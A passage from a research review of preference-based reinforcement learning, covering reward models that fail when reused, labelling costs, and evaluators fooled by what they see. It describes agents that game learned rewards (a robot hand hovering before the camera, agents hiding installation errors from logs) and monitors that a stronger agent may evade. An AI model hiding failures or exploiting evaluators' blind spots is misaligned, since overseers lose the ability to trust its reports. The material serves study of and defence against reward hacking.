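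McKinney and colleagues are cautious about applying their results to larger tasks. The cheetah's true reward is very simple, and they say it is unclear whether the Atari failures have the same cause. In an even smaller grid, training the original agent for longer did not noticeably harm the new agents.

Retraining can also succeed. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) introduces REED, in which the reward model also learns how the environment responds to the agent's actions, so it can learn from unlabelled experience. On a two-legged and a four-legged walking robot, new agents trained on frozen REED rewards did about as well as or better than agents trained on the true reward. New agents trained on ordinary PEBBLE rewards did worse than, as well as or better than the original agent, depending on the number of labels. PEBBLE's agents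 explore before the first labels, a stage that McKinney and colleagues left out, so PEBBLE's labels probably covered more varied behaviour.

### High accuracy, bad behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, show that researchers cannot tell a reusable reward model from a fragile one just by checking its predictions on labels it has not seen. For each of three robot tasks, they generated 52,326 synthetic labels, using runs of a trained policy with varying amounts of random action mixed in. They collected all the labels in advance, trained a reward model on them, and tested it on 1,770 new pairs. Then they trained policies on the learned reward and on the true reward.

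| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The failing policies had higher predicted reward than the successful ones, so the learning algorithm was not at fault. In the reaching task, the failing policy had a predicted return of 45.0, compared with 3.4 for the policy trained on the true reward. It folded the arm and spun it very fast. Good runs in the training data happened to have slightly higher joint speeds, so the reward model assigned a small reward to speed. Spinning produced speeds far beyond anything in the data, and the small rewards added up.

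The feeding robot failed because its reward model learned to reward a smaller *signed* difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth, rather than a smaller distance. In most of the training runs, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, where the two measures agree. Once the spoon passes the mouth, the signed difference becomes negative and keeps falling, so moving the spoon behind the patient's head earns more predicted reward than feeding the patient.

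Tien and colleagues also made the labels noisier in several ways, such as by reversing 10 percent of them. Policies got much worse while the reward models' accuracy stayed high. Some reward models with 99.5 percent accuracy on validation data produced worse policies than others with 98.5 percent. Hiding information from the reward model had a similar effect. When the reward model could not observe the food, the feeding robot brought an empty spoon to the mouth and succeeded only 4 percent of the time. A policy with the same limited view could still learn the task from the true reward.

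As a remedy, Tien and colleagues tried one way of penalising the agent for straying from the behaviour in the training data, with a second network measuring how far it had strayed. Performance got even worse, because the agent could exploit that network's errors too.

### Why a low error is no guarantee

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), Fluri, Lang and colleagues prove that this gap between accuracy and behaviour is a general problem. They also show that if the training data include every possible step at least occasionally, a low enough average error guarantees a policy close to the best one. But the required error depends on how rare the rarest steps are, and it can be far too low to achieve in practice.

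A reward model can make a very bad policy look best even when its average error is very low. For any error above zero, some plausible sets of training data make this possible.

Suppose all the steps a bad policy would take make up only one in a thousand of the steps in the data. A reward model could be exactly right on the rest and give the bad policy's steps the highest possible reward. Its average error would be at most 0.1 percent of the range of rewards, yet no policy would have a higher predicted return than the bad one. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems remain when training penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy, as is common with language models.

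*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives an upper bound, for language models, on how much damage a reward model's error can do. The bound depends on the error on the training data and on a factor that grows as the policy moves into situations that are rare in those data. Online feedback keeps this factor small for the current policy by adding data on what it does, but the factor can still be large for a new agent that behaves differently.

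*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tries to reduce the mismatch in language models without new labels, by giving more weight to old labels on outputs that resemble the current policy's. This can make better use of existing labels, but it can't provide information about behaviour they don't cover.

### Repairing a reward and training again

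Starting from a hand-written reward may leave fewer gaps for the labels to fill. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) keep the written reward and use preferences to learn a correction for each step. In one of their tasks, the written reward is the average speed of traffic on a highway. A policy trained on that reward makes self-driving cars block the on-ramp so that other vehicles can't merge.

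In each round, the evaluator compares runs of the current policy with runs of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human drivers. The training loss keeps the correction near zero when the written reward already ranks a pair correctly. If the ranking is wrong, the loss favours lowering the reward of the worse run over raising that of the better one. This suits most known cases of reward hacking, in which the reward for some unwanted behaviour is too high.

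Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method with synthetic labels on traffic control, pandemic lockdown rules, insulin dosing and a small grid game about watering tomatoes. In all four tasks, averaged over three runs, it ended up matching or beating every alternative, including a version of the 2017 method that learned its reward from scratch. In every task except insulin dosing, the alternatives were less stable, and their performance could swing or decline as more labels came in. So outside Atari, online feedback did not reliably keep agents from getting worse.

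Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then tested retraining, citing the failures McKinney and colleagues had found. New policies trained on the frozen, repaired rewards came close to the best possible performance in the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks. When the new policies were trained for longer than those used during the repair, performance held up in the traffic task and improved in the pandemic task, but the insulin policy eventually deteriorated. The researchers recommend training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair, which means the repaired reward is safe to use only for about that much training.

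They also prove that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy under the true reward. The proof assumes error-free labels for every pair of runs from the two policies, and it compares only those two. It does not rule out longer training finding a worse policy with a higher predicted reward, as seems to have happened with insulin.

### A stored goal or a temporary guide

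McKinney and colleagues argue that if a learned reward works only for the agent trained alongside it, the method has not learned a reward function. At most it has learned a policy, with the reward as an aid during training. By that standard, the 2017 results do not show that the reward models had learned the goal, because every score came from an agent trained alongside its reward model. Christiano and colleagues report no test with a new agent.

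The 2018 test suggests that whether a learned reward model can train another agent depends on the game. Ibarz and colleagues report no collapse in six of the games, so those reward models may have captured enough of the goal. The three failures came in the games where exploration is hardest, and in at least two of them most pairs of clips contained no reward to compare. The original agents' scores did not predict the failures, because Ibarz and colleagues had deliberately chosen reward models from the best runs.

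The 2017 method is therefore best understood as producing a reward model that works alongside its own agent and evaluator. The reward model may also work without them, but only retraining can show whether it does. This hardly matters for a backflipping robot, whose owner can keep the finished policy and discard the reward model, but it matters a great deal if someone wants to train a better agent later or let the same agent keep learning after the evaluators leave, as in the experiments in *Pref-GUIDE* (2025). Without a reward model that passes the retraining test, someone has to keep providing labels for as long as the agent is learning.

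## 2017 to 2026: what the labels cost

A method that needs someone to keep labelling for as long as an agent learns is practical only if the labels are cheap. Christiano and colleagues thought they already were. They estimated that 5,000 labels for an Atari game take about five hours, which comes to $36 at the US minimum wage. The computing cost about $25 for a day on a rented machine with 16 processors and one graphics card.

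"Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences" concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns. Labels made up 59 percent of the $61 total, so even a method that needed none would save only about $36. Researchers have still tried to reduce the number of labels, usually arguing that human feedback is expensive.

### The 2017 bill

The $36 estimate is low. It assumes 3.6 seconds per label, while contractors averaged three to five, so a full run of 5,500 labels would take between 4.6 and 7.6 hours. It also leaves out the five minutes each contractor had to spend playing the game, the pairs they marked "can't tell", and the time they lost when the server ran out of clips. Even tripled, the estimate would be only about $110 per game.

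Labeling took less time for the simulated robots than for Atari. At three to five seconds each, 700 labels take 35 to 58 minutes, roughly consistent with the half hour that Christiano and colleagues give as the minimum for their experiments with people. Their introduction gives fifteen minutes, which is too short for 700 labels.

Christiano and colleagues also advertised how little of the agent's experience people had to judge. The preprint's abstract puts the share at less than 1 percent, while the conference abstract puts it at about 0.1 percent. For a full Atari run, the share was 0.55 percent. For the backflip, it was about 1.1 percent, because 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips last 45 minutes and the robot practised for about 70 hours. For the Enduro car that kept level with the others, 1,300 pairs of clips make 65,000 steps out of four million frames, or 1.6 percent if each frame counts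 as a step. All three shares are above 0.1 percent, and only the full Atari run's is below 1 percent.

The share is a poor guide to cost because it falls whenever the agent trains for longer, even if the evaluator does the same amount of work.

### Do demonstrations halve the work?

Ibarz and colleagues assumed a rate of 750 labels an hour, or 4.8 seconds each. At that rate, their full schedule of 6,800 labels takes about nine hours and would cost around $65 at the 2017 wage. They also added the demonstrator's playing time, at 15 steps a second. The 17,949 recorded steps of Montezuma's Revenge took 20 minutes, the same time as 250 labels. The average playing time across the nine games is 37 minutes.

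The clearest evidence for the estimate that demonstrations typically halve the human time is a comparison across all nine games. Scores are rescaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is the best result any version achieved in that game. With demonstrations, automatic labels and 3,400 ordinary labels, even the worst game had a higher rescaled score than the median game with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. The version with demonstrations took about 5.2 hours of human time, including the recordings, which is 57 percent of the 9.1 hours the other version took.

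The overall halving averages a few very large savings with several games that had none, so it is not typical of individual games. In Q\*bert, demonstrations and 1,133 labels took 2.9 hours and worked better than nine hours of labelling alone, a saving of two-thirds. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, labels alone never worked, so a saving can't be calculated. In the games where demonstrations made no difference or did harm, recording them only added work.

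The estimate also treats an hour of play as equal to an hour of labelling. But an expert game tester's time presumably costs more than the minimum wage, and the recordings don't include any earlier practice.

Labels also had to arrive on schedule, so somebody had to be available day and night to provide them. A ten-day run with human labels needed around 42 sessions, one about every six hours. After the first 500 labels, a session averaged 150 labels and took 12 minutes. The labeling took only nine hours in total.

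### Exploring before the first question

In 2017, a quarter of the robots' labels went on clips of random behaviour. Lee and colleagues designed PEBBLE to get more out of these early questions. Before anyone gives a label, the agent spends 10,000 steps exploring, with a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations:

reward = log(distance to the k-th nearest situation in the agent's stored experience)

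If a robot has already spent a thousand steps lying on its back, another such step is close to many stored ones and earns little reward, while rolling over or half standing up earns more. The agent doesn't imitate anyone, so exploration gives it no human-like behaviour. But the evaluator's first clips now show a range of movements, so choosing between them gives the reward model more information.

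The second way to reduce the number of labels needed is to reuse experience. PEBBLE trains its policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm, and recalculates the stored rewards whenever the reward model changes. A new label therefore also corrects what the agent learns from its earlier behaviour. On a four-legged walking robot, this relabelling improved performance significantly, and exploration improved it further. Exploration also helped a reimplementation of the 2017 method on two of the three robots.

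With 1,400 synthetic labels, twice the number used for the 2017 robots, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward on three running and walking tasks. The rebuilt 2017 method fell short on those tasks even with 2,100 labels, so PEBBLE's saving appears only when both methods are compared on the same tasks. For six tasks with a simulated robot arm, such as opening a door or a drawer, Lee and colleagues set budgets from 2,500 to 50,000 labels. At 750 labels an hour, the largest budget would take a person about 67 hours.

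The behaviours that Lee and colleagues taught by labelling clips themselves took far less:

- With 50 labels, a cart learned to swing a pole.
- With another 50, Hopper learned to do a backflip.
- With 200, a four-legged robot learned to wave one of its front legs.
- With 200, a two-legged robot learned to walk on both legs. An agent trained on the benchmark's own reward had earned the maximum score while walking on one.

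None of these took more than an hour of human time. The backflip needed 50 labels, down from 900 in 2017, although nobody compared the quality of the two backflips. The trainers had designed the algorithm, and contractors might have needed more labels.

### Starting from nothing in 2026

Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, kept to the 2017 conditions in their main experiments, using no recordings, pretrained networks or earlier labels. Their agent can plan because it learns to predict how its environment responds to its actions as well as which behaviour the evaluator prefers. At each step, a planner simulates hundreds of action sequences, 7 or 11 steps long, and scores each one by adding a bonus for uncertainty to the predicted reward. The program estimates uncertainty mainly from disagreement among several copies of the learned models. The agent carries out the first action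 of the highest-scoring sequence and then plans again.

The bonus directs the agent towards behaviour that may be good but isn't yet covered by its experience and labels. The program chooses which pairs of clips to ask about in a similar way, by adding the reward models' disagreement about a pair to their average prediction that the first clip will be preferred. After the labels run out, a learned policy replaces the planner.

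Nabail and colleagues tested UBP2 on ten tasks with a simulated robot arm. The limit on labels ranged from 500 for closing a door to 10,000 for using a hammer, which would take a person between 40 minutes and 13 hours to provide. Averaged over training, UBP2 succeeded 76 percent of the time, compared with 61 to 63 percent for three other methods. Without its method for choosing questions, its average fell to 69 percent. This is a clearer benefit from choosing questions than anyone found in the Atari experiments.

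Lee and colleagues had allowed 25,000 labels for opening a drawer and 50,000 for sweeping an object into a hole. Nabail and colleagues allowed 5,000. UBP2 accounts for only part of this reduction. It did much better than the other methods on the drawer task (78 percent against at most 44), but on the sweeping task an older method, RUNE, did almost as well without planning.

A program gave all of these labels, so the experiments don't show how many UBP2 would need from people. Saving labels this way also takes extra computation, because the planner samples 512 action sequences in each of six rounds before every step. In separate tests on a walking and a running robot, where the agents had to learn from camera images, they didn't start from scratch, because Nabail and colleagues used DINOv2, an image encoder that other researchers had already trained on a large collection of pictures.

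### Ten labels and a large video collection

Other recent methods use far fewer labels because the agent has much more to learn from. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced VOTP, which starts with ten labelled pairs but also needs a large stock of recorded behaviour and a video encoder trained on clips of everyday human activities. The encoder turns each clip into a list of numbers, and clips of similar movements tend to get similar lists.

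VOTP uses these lists to copy the ten labels onto thousands of other pairs. Suppose an evaluator preferred clip A to clip B, and the program has to guess the preference between two new clips, C and D. It first matches old clips to new ones by *optimal transport*, a calculation that spreads a fixed amount of "mass" from the old clips to the new ones while keeping the total distance small. Say that A sends 0.4 to C and 0.1 to D, while B sends 0.1 to C and 0.4 to D. The evidence that C is better is then

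0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.15

The largest possible value here is 0.25, so the normalised score is 0.6. VOTP keeps only guesses whose score passes a threshold, which Luu and colleagues set between 0.15 and 0.45 depending on the task. With more labelled pairs, VOTP adds up the evidence from all of them.

Luu and colleagues copied ten labels to 10,000 unlabelled pairs for walking and hopping robots and to 50,000 for a robot arm. The resulting agents came close to the performance of agents trained on the true reward, but agents trained on the ten labels alone did not. Without the copied labels, a reward model needed about 50 to 100 labels to match the true reward on the walking and hopping tasks, and about 1,000 on the arm tasks.

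These numbers are not comparable with the 5,500 labels of 2017, because the agents learned entirely from stored behaviour rather than by trial and error. The labels were needed only to identify which parts of the recordings to copy. In two of the four datasets for walking and hopping, half of the recorded behaviour came from expert policies.

The same trade-off is clearer in a test on a real robot arm. A person gave five labels for lifting a banana and ten for opening a drawer, which is less than a minute's work at the usual rate. But somebody also had to use a keyboard to steer the arm through 40 to 50 attempts at each task, which must have taken far longer than the labelling. VOTP then succeeded in eight of ten trials with the banana and seven of ten with the drawer, compared with five of ten on each for an agent trained without the copied labels. With so few trials, a difference of two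 or three successes could be chance.

Luu and colleagues also needed human labels for one simulated test, which used a set of recordings from a hopping robot. Synthetic labels didn't work there for any of the methods, even in large numbers, so they used human labels that other researchers had collected. Human labels can therefore be more useful than synthetic ones, although the average results on Atari might suggest otherwise.

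### Recordings without a demonstrator

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) starts from recordings of agents that explored without any task, so collecting the behaviour need not take up anyone's time. The networks first learn which situations tend to follow from each action. They also learn a policy that can pursue many different goals, each described by a list of a few hundred numbers. The method then uses the labels to find the right list, which is a much smaller problem than training a reward model from scratch. If the networks are frozen, this search has a convex loss, so it can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the best solution. The full method also uses the labels to adjust the networks.

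On four tasks with a four-legged robot, cutting the number of labels from 2,000 to 200 lowered the score by only about 10 percent. One round of pretraining can also serve many tasks, so each reuse lowers the average amount of pretraining per task.

The method works poorly when the recordings lack the behaviour a task requires. In a task where a point has to move to one corner of a square, agents scored 927 for the top left corner and 6 for the bottom right. Yang and colleagues attribute the low score mainly to the exploring agents, which had rarely visited the bottom right. More labels on the same recordings could hardly have helped.

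Most of these labels were synthetic, but Yang and colleagues used three sets of human labels on robot manipulation. Their method clearly beat the best alternative on one, roughly matched it on another and did slightly worse on the third. They did not compare human and synthetic labels on the same recordings, so the tests show that the method works with human labels but not how much people's mistakes reduce its performance.

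### Labels from other tasks

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PrefO2O*, go furthest and use no labels on a new task. They train a reward model on labels from earlier tasks, then use optimal transport to guess preferences between clips of the new one. They report that the resulting agents perform at least as well as agents trained on human labels for the new task.

Someone still has to label the earlier tasks. According to Wang and colleagues, a previous method of this kind needed thousands of labels on each of about ten tasks, then hundreds or thousands more on the new one. PrefO2O needs far fewer, but it assumes that people's preferences are partly shared across tasks, such as a liking for efficient movements and a steady grip. That is plausible when a robot learns to open a drawer after learning to open a door. The method would help less with a task unlike any earlier one, such as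 the first backflip.

### Is the price still the problem?

At 750 labels an hour, the human time for one task compares as follows:

| Work | Labels | Labelling time | Who gave them | What else the agent had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, robots | 700 | 56 minutes | People | Nothing |
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | 5,500 | 7.3 hours | People | Nothing |
| Ibarz and colleagues, full schedule | 6,800 | 9.1 hours | People or a program | 12 to 84 minutes of demonstrations |
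| Lee and colleagues, new behaviours | 50 to 200 | 4 to 16 minutes | The researchers | Its own exploration |
| Lee and colleagues, robot arm | 2,500 to 50,000 | 3.3 to 67 hours | A program | Its own exploration |
| Nabail and colleagues, robot arm | 500 to 10,000 | 40 minutes to 13 hours | A program | Nothing |
| Luu and colleagues, real robot arm | 5 to 10 | Under a minute | A person | Recordings and a video encoder |
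| Yang and colleagues, four-legged robot | 200 to 2,000 | 16 minutes to 2.7 hours | A program | Recorded exploration |

These times are manageable for a single behaviour in simulation. Even 50,000 labels would cost only about $480 at the 2017 wage. The cost matters more when it recurs, as with a robot that must learn a hundred tasks, or in research. Nabail and colleagues did 115 training runs of UBP2 in their main experiment, with budgets totalling 365,000 labels. People would have needed about 490 hours to provide those labels, which probably helps explain why a program did it.

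Labeling also takes longer when a task is hard to judge. If the clips had to be so long that each pair took a minute to judge, the 5,500 labels for an Atari game would take 92 hours instead of seven.

Paying for more labels can correct some mistakes. In Pong, Ibarz and colleagues found that extra human labels improved the agent significantly, although a few synthetic ones were enough. If each evaluator is wrong 10 percent of the time, the upper end of what they measured, having three people judge every pair independently and taking the majority answer lowers the error rate to 2.8 percent. A run with 6,800 labels would then take 27 hours and still cost only about $200.

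A majority vote doesn't help when the evaluators share the same mistaken preference. If all three mark a clip down because the character dies in Montezuma's Revenge, the majority will be wrong every time, and paying more people who share that preference won't correct the error. For tasks like those of 2017 and 2018, the difficulty of judging clips is therefore a bigger constraint than the price of labels.

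Using fewer labels can tighten this limit further, because each judgment then has more influence. At the error rates of 5 to 10 percent measured on Atari, a set of ten labels has a 40 to 65 percent chance of containing at least one mistake. VOTP may copy that mistake onto thousands of other pairs, whereas in 2017 it would have been a single label among thousands.

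## 2017 to 2026: evaluators fooled by what they see

Even careful evaluators can agree on a wrong label if the clip is misleading. In *evaluator fooling*, an agent earns good labels for behaviour that only looks right. This differs from errors caused by missing labels because the evaluator has watched the bad behaviour and approved of it.

### The hand in front of the camera

OpenAI briefly described the best-known case in its June 2017 post announcing the method. A robot being trained to grasp objects instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp it. OpenAI then added thick white lines to the scene, which made it easy for the evaluators to judge depth.

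OpenAI did not report how many runs ended this way, how many labels the evaluators gave, or how often the hand really grasped anything, before or after OpenAI added the lines. The paper by Christiano and colleagues has no grasping task. The case therefore shows that an agent can fool its evaluators, but not how common this is. The only evidence that the lines worked is OpenAI's remark that it "addressed this particular problem" by adding them.

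### Honest labels for the wrong behaviour

An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone being careless. Suppose a half-trained hand succeeds in 20 percent of its real attempts to grasp, and the evaluator can see when it does. Suppose another hand just hovers in front of the camera and never grasps anything, but looks successful to the evaluator 95 percent of the time.

The evaluator compares one clip of each. With probability 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, only the hovering hand looks successful, so the evaluator prefers it. With probability 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, only the real attempt looks successful. In the remaining 23 percent of cases, either both clips look successful or neither does, and the evaluator calls a tie. If each tie counts as half a vote for either side, hovering gets 87.5 percent of the votes. Under the plain Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model fits these labels best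 when the total reward for a hovering clip is about 1.9 (ln 7) higher than for a real attempt.

More labels, even those collected online, would only reinforce the reward model's higher score for hovering. A hand that grasped successfully 90 percent of the time would still score only 0.045, compared with 0.095 for hovering. The agent is unlikely to reach that success rate anyway, because it gets more reward from hovering than from practising the grasp.

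A better view helps. Suppose depth lines cut the share of hovering clips that look successful from 95 to 10 percent. The evaluator then prefers the real attempt with probability 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18 and hovering with probability 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08. Grasping now wins more comparisons than hovering, even though the hand still fails in four out of five attempts.

### Did the hand deceive anyone?

On the weaker reading of the grasping case, the agent tried many movements, and training kept those that looked like grasping because they earned more reward. On the stronger reading, the agent had some representation of a person watching and of what that person would believe, and used it to mislead them.

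The evidence supports only the weaker reading. In the 2017 method, the policy receives a predicted reward for each step and no information about who gave the labels or what they could see. Trial and error is enough to find hovering, which is probably much easier to stumble on than a firm grip. A hand that grasped properly whenever nobody was recording might be evidence for the stronger reading, but OpenAI reported nothing of the kind. Even a hand that moved whenever the camera moved would not be conclusive, since an agent that could observe the camera might learn that by trial and error too.

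Either way, the evaluator ends up with a false belief and the owner ends up with a robot that can't grasp, so a theory of the problem can leave out the agent's inner workings.

### Looking good and being good

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, cite the robot hand and work out what training does when the evaluator sees only part of what happens. In their model, the agent sees the full state of the world, while the evaluator sees an observation of it, such as a camera image or a log file. The evaluator forms a belief about what really happened and tends to prefer the run with the higher expected return under that belief. Ordinary training uses the labels as if they were judgments of what really happened.

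Lang and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons, ordinary training favours the policy that the evaluator believes has the highest average return, which may not be the one with the highest average true return. The proof assumes that the same state always produces the same observation.

The evaluator can be wrong in two directions. The overestimation error, E⁺, is the average amount by which runs look better than they are, counting zero for runs that don't. The underestimation error, E⁻, is the average amount by which they look worse. The definitions imply that

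J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two failures relative to the policy with the highest true return. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its overestimation error and J_obs are both higher than that policy's. It shows *overjustification* if its underestimation error and true return are both lower, meaning it gives up real performance to make its good work visible.

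In Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, illustrated deceptive inflation and overjustification with a child told to clean the house. In deceptive inflation, the child sweeps the dirt under the couch. In overjustification, the child carries the broom through the living room on every trip so that the parents notice the work, although the detour takes longer and they are trying to watch television.

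The main theorem is that if training on such labels produces a policy that is not truly the best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best to the evaluator, then the trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The trained policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so the left side of the equation above is larger. The right side must then be larger too, which requires a higher E⁺ or a lower E⁻.

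In the invented grasping example, let a real grasp be worth 1 and anything else 0, and suppose the evaluator believes whatever the clip appears to show. Attempting to grasp has J = 0.2 and J_obs = 0.2, while hovering has J = 0 and J_obs = 0.95. Switching from attempting to hovering raises the overestimation error from 0 to 0.95 and leaves the underestimation error at 0, so this is pure deceptive inflation.

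Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the theorem as a condition on the evaluator's error. A worse policy can look best only if the error favours it over the best policy by at least as much as it loses in true return. Hovering loses 0.2 in true return and gains 0.95 from the evaluator's error, so it easily meets this condition.

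Emmons told Filan that the definition of deceptive inflation deliberately leaves out the agent's mental processes and covers deception learned by "trial and error". The hovering hand therefore counts as deceptive in this technical sense even on the weaker reading. The theorem does not prove that the agent intended to mislead.

The theorem also doesn't quantify the expected harm. Even a tiny increase in overestimation counts as inflation if the policy also looks better than the best one. The theorem describes a policy that training has fully optimised against unlimited labels, which the 2017 agents never had.

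### How suspicious should an evaluator be?

Lang and colleagues work through two small examples in which an agent installs software and the evaluator sees only the log. In the first, the agent has to install a graphics driver and then a second package, whose installation may fail. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. An evaluator who sees no message about the second package can't tell whether the agent never tried to install it or hid a failure. If the evaluator thinks a hidden failure is unlikely, they give a failed installation better labels when the agent hides the error, so the agent learns to hide errors.

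In the second example, a successful installation normally leaves no message. The agent can turn on detailed logging, which proves that the installation worked but fills the log with text the evaluator doesn't want to read. If the evaluator suspects that a missing message means the agent did nothing, the agent learns to produce the long log, which is a case of overjustification.

Lang and colleagues calculated how suspicious the evaluator has to be for the learned behaviour to switch, then trained agents with a simulated evaluator at various levels of suspicion. In the first example, the agents switched exactly where the theory predicted. In the second, the theory failed in only four settings. Both examples are toy problems with a handful of states, so the results confirm the calculation but provide little evidence about how real evaluators behave.

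The examples suggest that an evaluator can be too trusting or too suspicious. In his interview with Filan, Emmons accepted the description of overjustification as a tax on caution. He also found it hopeful that the same training that rewards an agent for hiding its failures rewards it for making its successes visible. Someone who mainly fears hidden failures may accept a robot that wastes time proving it did the job.

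Perfect reasoning doesn't make up for missing evidence. Emmons gives the example of a robot that washes dishes in a room without a camera. The evaluator may have well-calibrated beliefs about what usually happens there and still be unable to tell a good run from a bad one. The robot could bring out a clean porcelain plate as proof, but it would risk dropping the plate.

### What a model of the evaluator can recover

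If researchers know what the evaluator could see and how the evaluator interprets it, they can train the reward model on the assumption that the labels reflect what the evaluator believed had happened. Lang and colleagues ask how much of the true goal this method can recover with unlimited labels.

The answer depends on which situations the evaluator can't tell apart. Suppose an evaluator who sees an apparent grasp believes it is real with probability 0.7. The labels then reveal only the combination

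0.7 × (value of a real grasp) + 0.3 × (value of hovering)

Values of 1 and 0 give 0.7, but so do values of 0.4 and 1.4, which make hovering the better behaviour. Labels on such clips cannot distinguish the two pairs of values, however many are collected. Clips that contain the same situations can distinguish them if they also contain clues that change the evaluator's belief. Lang and colleagues call whatever remains undetermined, apart from a harmless constant, the *ambiguity*, and prove that it is exactly what cannot be recovered with a correct model of the evaluator.

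The researchers tested this on four versions of the software examples. Ordinary training found the best policy in none of them, while training with a correct model of the evaluator found it in three. In the fourth, the agent still hid its errors. The researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the labels left the goal ambiguous in that version too.

A small error in the model of the evaluator causes only a small error in the learned goal, provided the labels fit only one goal. But when they fit several, correcting for what the evaluator can't see can produce a worse policy than making no correction. Lang and colleagues construct a case where this happens even though the learned goal fits all the labels.

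The approach also requires someone to write down the evaluator's beliefs, which nobody did for the 2017 contractors. Lang and colleagues admit that people don't form beliefs about the complete state of a complex environment, and suggest modelling what people expect about the features that matter to them. Li and colleagues object that hand-specified belief models don't carry over to open-ended tasks.

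A simpler change is to control what information the reward model receives. In the 2017 robotics experiments, evaluators watched videos, while the reward model received the robot's observations and actions. A reward model given a grasping hand's exact position could learn to reward a certain spot in front of the camera, since clips of the hand there get good labels. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes giving the reward model only what the evaluator saw. It might then learn that a held object is good, and could in theory apply this correctly when it later receives fuller information. But as long as it receives only the misleading picture, it will presumably keep rewarding hovering.

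### Showing the evaluator more

OpenAI took a more direct route by adding white lines to the picture. The written instructions from 2017 contain another, less noticed remedy. In the Pendulum task, the cart could carry the pendulum off the side of the screen, so Christiano and colleagues told evaluators to prefer a pendulum they could see standing up to one they couldn't see. Without this rule, an evaluator might have marked such pairs "can't tell", which would not have discouraged the agent from leaving the screen.

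No camera angle shows the force at a robot's joints, so "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) dropped the penalty for that force. On a real robot, the force would still wear out the joints, and the owner would have to pay for the damage.

Another option is to let the evaluator wait. *RLHS* (2025) argues that the problem arises whenever people are very uncertain about what is happening or what will happen next, and proposes collecting feedback in hindsight. For the grasping hand, a few more seconds might have been enough, because evaluators would have seen the hand move away and the object stay on the table.

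Lang and colleagues also mention combining many quick judgments based on partial views with a few that take more effort and use full information. In the grasping example, someone could check a small sample of clips using footage from a second camera. The sample would have to include enough hovering clips to outweigh the misleading labels.

Li and colleagues use a second model to monitor language models that act as agents. The monitor reads the full record of what the agent did and earns a reward for exposing deception, while a fixed third model checks its claims. Each confirmed claim lowers the agent's reward. The monitor keeps training along with the agent because a stronger agent may learn to evade a fixed monitor. In a simulated web shop, the method raised the rate of tasks completed without deception by 39.8 percent over the best alternative. The proof that the agent ends up honest requires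 the checker's errors to stay below half the reward for a correct claim and the penalties to exceed what the agent gains by deceiving.

### A model in the evaluator's chair

Since 2017, researchers have increasingly replaced the human evaluator with a *vision-language model*, a network that is trained on many images and texts and can answer questions about a picture. It costs less than a person and doesn't tire, but like a person, it can misread a picture.

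A 2025 student project at Stanford came close to repeating the grasping-hand case with a vision-language model, Gemma-3, in place of human evaluators. The model scored images of a simulated robot arm that had to move its gripper to a red target. The students chose this task partly because it resembled OpenAI's.

They tested the evaluator before training anything. When the gripper and the target lay in a plane parallel to the screen, the evaluator's scores correlated at 0.6 with how close the two really were. When one was behind the other along the camera's line of sight, the correlation was −0.2. Moving the gripper along that line hardly changes its position in a single camera's image, so the evaluator had little information about its distance from the target.

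The trained arm exploited this weakness. In tests with 100 random targets, more than 80 percent of its final positions lay in a narrow corridor along the camera's axis, and it reached the target only 7 percent of the time. The students then had half of the parallel simulations show the scene from the front and half from the side. A gripper that looks right from both directions has to be near the target, because the two lines of sight cross there. Success rose to 41 percent, and most of the failures were near misses, since 95 percent of runs ended within 0.12 units of the target and success required 0.05.

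This is the most detailed evidence so far for the explanation of the grasping hand, because the study first measured the evaluator's blind spot and then found that the agent's behavior fell within it. The evidence comes from one task and only a few training runs, since each run took about 35 hours. The model also gave scores directly, without comparisons or a separate reward model.

An evaluator can also go wrong when the camera shows everything it needs. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics, gave full marks to a robot that was supposed to place a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it in the air above. The model gave only two out of five to a robot that had pulled a drawer open.

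Undeserved high scores are usually more dangerous in training than undeserved low ones, because the agent will seek them out. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to fit a nut onto a peg, using a vision-language model to judge success. The model often reported success as soon as the arm picked up the nut. In five runs, the predicted reward rose but the arm never completed the task.

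Their remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the evaluator's instructions. A second model looks at a few recorded demonstrations and at the evaluator's mistakes on them, then proposes a new wording. The program keeps it if it improves this score:

(share of unfinished clips judged unfinished) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips judged finished)

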